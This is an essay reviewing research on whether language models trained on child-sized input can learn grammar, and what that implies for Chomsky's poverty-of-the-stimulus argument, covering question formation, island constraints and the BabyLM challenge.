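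The models may learn impossible languages less well, but that doesn't show they have the same limits as people. Chomsky claims that children would never acquire a counting rule in the normal way, whereas GPT-2 learned one, though less well than the control. Some changes that no human language makes, such as swapping the first and third words, also seem not to affect how well the models learn. The difficulty of a language for the models tracks the distance between related words more closely than it tracks whether linguists consider the language possible. Bowers and Mitchell argue that a model's success with some impossible languages counts against it as a model of how people learn, and they are right if children could not learn those languages. The evidence that children couldn't is mostly that nobody has found a human language like these.

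The stronger claim that this property "can't be modified" is also doubtful, because how easily a network learns an impossible language varies with its design. Recurrent networks showed less preference for English than transformers did, and DeBERTa did not share GPT-2's preference for local patterns. Christopher Potts, another of Kallini's co-authors, told Quanta Magazine that the team was looking for changes to the network that would make impossible languages even harder to learn.

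## Can a model learn grammar from as little language as a child hears?

Chomsky believes in a universal grammar mainly because children seem to know more about their language than they could have learned from what they hear. Linguists call this the argument from the poverty of the stimulus. According to *Large Language Models and the Rationalist Empiricist Debate* (2024), Chomsky's standard example was how English speakers form yes-or-no questions.

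English forms a yes-or-no question by moving the main clause's auxiliary verb (a word like "is", "can" or "will") to the front. But the sentences a child hears, like "The man is happy" and "Is the man happy?", also fit a simpler rule, which is to move the first auxiliary. The two rules give different results for "The man who is tall is happy", where another auxiliary comes before the main one. Moving the first auxiliary gives the ungrammatical "Is the man who tall is happy?", while moving the main one gives the correct "Is the man who is tall happy?"

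Children seldom hear questions like that. In 2002 Julie Legate and Charles Yang estimated that less than 0.1% of what adults say to children could settle which rule is right. Yet in a 1987 experiment by Stephen Crain and Mineharu Nakayama, children aged three to five hardly ever followed the first-auxiliary rule. Their mistakes were usually ones like "Can the boy who is tall can read?", in which the child repeats the main auxiliary instead of moving it.

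*A Unified Assessment of the Poverty of the Stimulus Argument* (Yang, Bisazza and colleagues, 2026) sets the argument out in steps. A learner has to pick one rule from many. The input is too sparse and noisy to eliminate most of the wrong ones, but children reliably end up with the right one. They must therefore have innate, language-specific biases that lead them to it.

The premise about the input is disputable. A child who hears ten million words, in sentences averaging five words, hears two million sentences, and 0.1% of those is 2,000 examples. Other sentences may also provide indirect evidence, since "the man who is tall" behaves as a single unit in statements too.

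The conclusion also goes further than the premises. Infinitely many rules fit any finite set of sentences, so every learner needs some bias to choose among them. But the bias could be a general one that also helps with vision or planning, such as a tendency to group things into units.

### A learner without a grammar

A language model starts training with no rules of English and no built-in notion of a clause. If such a model learned the correct rule for forming questions from what a child hears, that input would be enough for at least one learner without an innate grammar. A failure would be less informative, because another network might succeed.

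The leading commercial models form questions correctly, but they trained on far more language than a child hears. The organisers of BabyLM, a competition to train models on small amounts of text, calculate that DeepMind's 2022 model Chinchilla trained on well over 10,000 words for every word a 13-year-old has heard. Later models have trained on much more. Llama 3's 15 trillion tokens are about 11 trillion words, if a token averages three-quarters of a word. Estimates of what a child hears by age five range from 6 to 60 million words, so even at the top of that range Llama 3 trained on nearly 190,000 words for each one the child heard.

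Models also train on a different kind of text from the speech children hear. Sentences on Wikipedia average 25 words, compared with five in recorded speech to children, and long sentences are more likely to contain the clauses that distinguish the two rules. A model that learns the right rule from the internet disproves the claim that no general learner could learn it from text, but it doesn't show that a child could learn it without innate grammar.

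### Training on speech to children

In *How poor is the stimulus?*, Yedetore, Linzen and colleagues (2023) trained ten transformers and ten recurrent networks to predict the next word in transcribed conversations with children. They took the transcripts from the CHILDES collection and removed everything the children said. This left 8.5 million words of North American English, slightly less than the 10 to 33 million words that American children hear by the age of three.

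They then gave each network six versions of a question and checked which one it gave the highest probability. For the statement "The dog who has seen a boy did try", the correct version is "Did the dog who has seen a boy try?" Only one of the six types ranked first less often than the correct one. The type that ranked first most often was "Has the dog who has seen a boy try?" These two questions differ only in their first word, so a network has to connect "did" with "try" across the clause in between. The networks could not do this reliably, although they did well on most of a set of other grammar tests.

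In a second experiment, the networks learned to turn statements into questions from about 11,000 real examples. Given new statements of the same kind, they nearly always began the question with the right word. But when the first auxiliary was not the main one, they chose the first auxiliary more often than the correct one, the main auxiliary. For some pairs of auxiliaries, they followed neither pattern and mostly chose the same word wherever it stood in the statement.

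Yedetore and colleagues think this supports the view that people have an innate bias towards hierarchical rules. They acknowledge that their networks had no access to intonation, meaning, sight or conversation, any of which might help a child. But the networks received text already divided into words, whereas children have to pick words out of a stream of sound.

Yang and colleagues extended the test to three more rules that children learn without much direct evidence:

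- Reflexive pronouns refer to something nearby, so in "The boy said the girl likes herself", English does not allow "himself".
- "Who do you want to laugh?" cannot become "Who do you wanna laugh?"
- A question word can't be linked to a position inside certain phrases, which linguists call islands. "Who did he trust Jack after seeing?" breaks this rule.

They trained networks on about three-quarters transcribed speech and one-quarter simple written text. For training sets of up to 50 million words, they also removed the sentences that directly showed the right rule for questions and for reflexive pronouns. Each test item paired a grammatical sentence with an ungrammatical one, so guessing would score 50%. The table compares transformers with a 5-gram model, which predicts each word from the four before it and cannot represent a clause.

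| | 5-gram, 10 million words | Transformer, 10 million | Transformer, 50 million | Transformer, 100 million (nothing removed) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions | 61% | 56% | 54% | 52% |
| Reflexive pronouns | 45% | 53% | 65% | 73% |
| "Wanna" | 77% | 78% | 85% | 92% |
| Islands | 58% | 68% | 72% | 82% |

Yang and colleagues emphasise that the transformers scored above chance on all four rules with only ten million words, and conclude that transformers can extract hierarchical patterns from indirect evidence. Above-chance scores like the 56% on questions are weak evidence for that conclusion, because the 5-gram model, which can't represent clauses, scored higher at every size. The results for reflexive pronouns and islands are more convincing, because there the transformers beat the 5-gram model and improved with more text.

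Restoring the direct examples to the training text made no consistent difference. The transformers trained on ten million words scored 55% on questions when the text included the examples and 56% when it didn't. The original GPT-2, trained on 40 gigabytes of web text, scored 79%, and GPT-5.4 scored above 90% on every part of the test. Transformers can evidently learn the question rule, but not from the language a child hears.

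Children improve much faster than the models. In Crain and Nakayama's experiment, the younger group formed 38% of the questions correctly, and the older group, aged about four and a half to six, formed 80% correctly. On reflexive pronouns, children's accuracy rises from 58% at age four to 89% at six. These children had to produce questions or respond to sentences, so their scores aren't directly comparable with the models'. But the models' question scores did not improve at all when their training text grew tenfold.

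### "What" and the gap it leaves

The most cited evidence against the argument concerns sentences like "I know what Anna bought yesterday". "Bought" normally needs an object, and here "what" supplies it from earlier in the sentence. Linguists call "what" the filler and the empty place after "bought" the gap. Each requires the other:

| | Object missing | Object present |
|---|---|---|
| With "what" | I know what Anna bought yesterday. | I know what Anna bought the bread yesterday. (wrong) |
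| With "that" | I know that Anna bought yesterday. (wrong) | I know that Anna bought the bread yesterday. |

Ethan Wilcox, Roger Levy and colleagues introduced a test based on this pattern in *What do RNN Language Models Learn about Filler-Gap Dependencies?* (2018). It uses surprisal (S), which is high for improbable words. A model that has learned the link should find a missing object less surprising after "what" than after "that", and a present object more surprising. The test adds the two effects:

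$$\big[S(\text{that, missing})-S(\text{what, missing})\big]+\big[S(\text{what, present})-S(\text{that, present})\big]$$

Suppose "yesterday" has a surprisal of 12 bits in the wrong sentence with "that" and 5 bits in the right one with "what", a difference of 7 bits. Suppose also that "the bread yesterday" has 18 bits after "what" and 14 after "that", a difference of 4 bits. The total is 11 bits. Inside an island, where English doesn't allow the link, the total should fall towards zero.

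A model might pass the island test just because it loses all earlier information when a sentence gets complicated. *What Syntactic Structures block Dependencies in RNN Language Models?* (2019) checked this with expectations about gender, such as whether "he" or "she" will follow. The networks carried some of these expectations into islands, so the islands had specifically weakened the link between filler and gap.

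Wilcox, Richard Futrell and Levy brought this work together in *Using Computational Models to Test Syntactic Learnability* (2024). They found that several networks had learned the link, even across many clauses, and most of the island constraints. They concluded that the poverty-of-the-stimulus argument fails for this structure. One network had trained on less than 100 million tokens, a plausible amount for an older child to have heard, but the text came from Wikipedia.

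Nur Lan, Emmanuel Chemla and Roni Katzir objected in 2024 that the networks had learned only the easy cases. English has exceptions to the island rules. "Which article did you file the report without reading?" is ungrammatical because the gap after "reading" is inside an island. But "Which article did you file without reading?" is grammatical, because another gap, after "file", makes the one after "reading" acceptable. Someone who knows only that islands block gaps would reject both sentences.

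Lan and colleagues found that networks trained on roughly child-sized amounts of text did not reliably prefer the grammatical sentences. The networks they tested included a transformer and a recurrent network that Yedetore and colleagues had trained on speech to children. Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon (2026), in *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax*, report that the transformer scored 31% and the recurrent network 49%, where guessing would give 50%. On a related construction, "Which article did you file and read?", the transformer scored 69% and the recurrent network 21%.

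When Lan and colleagues added artificial examples of these constructions to the training text, one of the networks improved considerably. This suggests that the network could represent the rule but that ordinary text had too few examples to teach it. Proponents of the poverty-of-the-stimulus argument make the same claim about children. It is less clear when people learn this rule. Adults know it, but they have heard and read far more than the ten million words in CHILDES.

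### The BabyLM challenge

Since 2023, BabyLM has invited researchers to find better ways for models to learn from little text. Its Strict track allows up to 100 million words and its Strict-Small track up to 10 million. *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (Choshen, Cotterell and colleagues, 2026) added a track for English, Dutch and Chinese. Entrants may choose their own text, and many use books and Wikipedia as well as speech.

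They may also train on the same text more than once. The first two rounds didn't limit the number of passes, but since 2025 the limit has been ten, or a billion words in total in the Strict track. A child hears each conversation once, so the models have an advantage even under the stricter rule.

The main grammar test is BLiMP, which has 67 sets of 1,000 sentence pairs. Individual people agree with the official answers about 90% of the time, and the majority of a group agrees 96% of the time. According to Bazin and colleagues, the winning Strict entry scored 85% in 2023, 86% in 2024 and 77% in 2025. The drop in 2025 is probably partly due to the new limit on repetition, since more passes over the training data had improved scores in 2024. However, the judges also consider tasks other than grammar when they choose winners.

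The 2025 round is the latest with published results. *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge* (Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues, 2025) reports that no Strict entry beat the best version of the previous year's winner, retrained under the new limit. The best entry averaged 58.4 points across the language tasks, compared with 63.0 for the retrained winner. In Strict-Small, the best entry narrowly won, 58.3 to 57.3.

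The fourth round was still running in the summer of 2026. On 6 May, the best English BLiMP score in the Strict track was 80.75%, according to *Right Tool, Right Job* (2026). In Strict-Small, *Looped GPT-BERT* (2026) reports 71.2% for a model with 12 million parameters, almost the same score as a reference model more than twice its size.

Many of the best entries learn at least partly by filling in missing words, as DeBERTa does, so they are not purely autoregressive. A GPT-2 model trained on 100 million words of the BabyLM text scored 75%.

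Bazin and colleagues conclude that consistently good grammar still requires "inhuman amounts of data". BLiMP scores alone don't establish this, because Charpentier and colleagues found that some entries did about as well on it as a 70-billion-parameter Llama model trained on vastly more text. If extra text hardly raises the score, a shortage of text can't be the main reason that small models fall short of people. The question-formation results are better evidence, because models trained on more text did much better there.

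Bazin and colleagues also note that the kind of text seems to matter little. GPT-2 models trained on 4.3 million words of CHILDES scored 61% on BLiMP, as did those trained on the same amount of Wikipedia text. But the evidence is mixed, because Yang and colleagues found an advantage for child-like text on their own test.

### Do language models refute Chomsky?

In a 2023 paper, *Modern Language Models Refute Chomsky's Approach to Language*, the psychologist Steven Piantadosi argued that the models succeed even though their architecture is "relatively unconstrained", so learning grammar doesn't require innate grammar. This is a good argument against the view that general-purpose learning could never produce grammar. It doesn't settle how children learn, because the models he had in mind had read thousands of times more language than any child hears.

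Jordan Kodner, Sarah Payne and Jeffrey Heinz made this objection in *Why Linguistics Will Thrive in the 21st Century* (2023). They note that young adults pass the LSAT, the American law-school admission test, without having read trillions of sentences. They also argue that the poverty of the stimulus follows from the basic problem of generalising from limited experience and doesn't depend on any particular theory of Chomsky's. That version of the argument is harder to refute but proves less, since Piantadosi could agree that learners need some bias and deny that it has to be specific to language. Transformers have biases too, such as the preference for nearby words that Kallini and colleagues observed.

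Katzir replied to Piantadosi that language models are poor theories of human linguistic cognition. Engineers built them to be useful, and he saw no reason to expect them to learn or represent language as people do. The psychologist Gary Lupyan takes nearly the opposite view. In *Large language models have learned to use language* (2025), he calls it "self-serving and unscientific" to judge the models by how well they fit one theory of language.

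Lupyan was commenting on a 2025 article by Futrell and Kyle Mahowald, *How Linguistics Learned to Stop Worrying and Love the Language Models*. They reject the views that language models can teach us nothing about human language and that the models make linguistic theory unnecessary. They see the models as working examples of how a learner can acquire grammar gradually from use, and think linguists still need theories to explain what the models have learned. Bazin and colleagues nevertheless list Futrell and Mahowald with Piantadosi among those who think the models refute the poverty-of-the-stimulus argument.

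Yedetore and colleagues are the most explicit about what would count against each position. The strongest nativist position is that no general-purpose learner will generalise as people do from a child's input, and a single network that did so would refute it. They add that passing their tests would not be enough, because the network might be using a shortcut the tests don't detect. Researchers would also have to examine how it reached its answers. The opposite extreme is the view that any learner that captures the statistical patterns of the input will find the right rule. Their own networks are a counterexample, since they predicted ordinary speech well and still got the questions wrong.

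Futrell and Mahowald (2026), in *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!*, warn against assuming that research in 2026 has reached the limit of what language models can reveal, so they would not accept the failures of current models as decisive. The warning is reasonable, but it also means that no failure so far counts against their position. Some linguists in Chomsky's tradition have protected their position in a similar way. Robert Berwick, Chomsky and colleagues wrote in 2011 that question formation was meant as an illustration for a general audience, so a network that learned it would not refute the rest of their case.

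If innate grammar gives children their advantage, building some grammar into a network should help. Yang and colleagues tried this with ten million words of child-like text. In one version, they trained the network's attention to reflect the distance between words in a sentence's grammatical structure. In another, they first trained the network on nested brackets to give it a general bias toward hierarchy. The first change improved scores on BLiMP and other broad tests, and helped with questions and reflexive pronouns, but not with islands. Combining the brackets with a temporary bias toward recent words helped with islands. No version consistently closed the gap with children, though these are only a few of the ways to build innate knowledge into a network.
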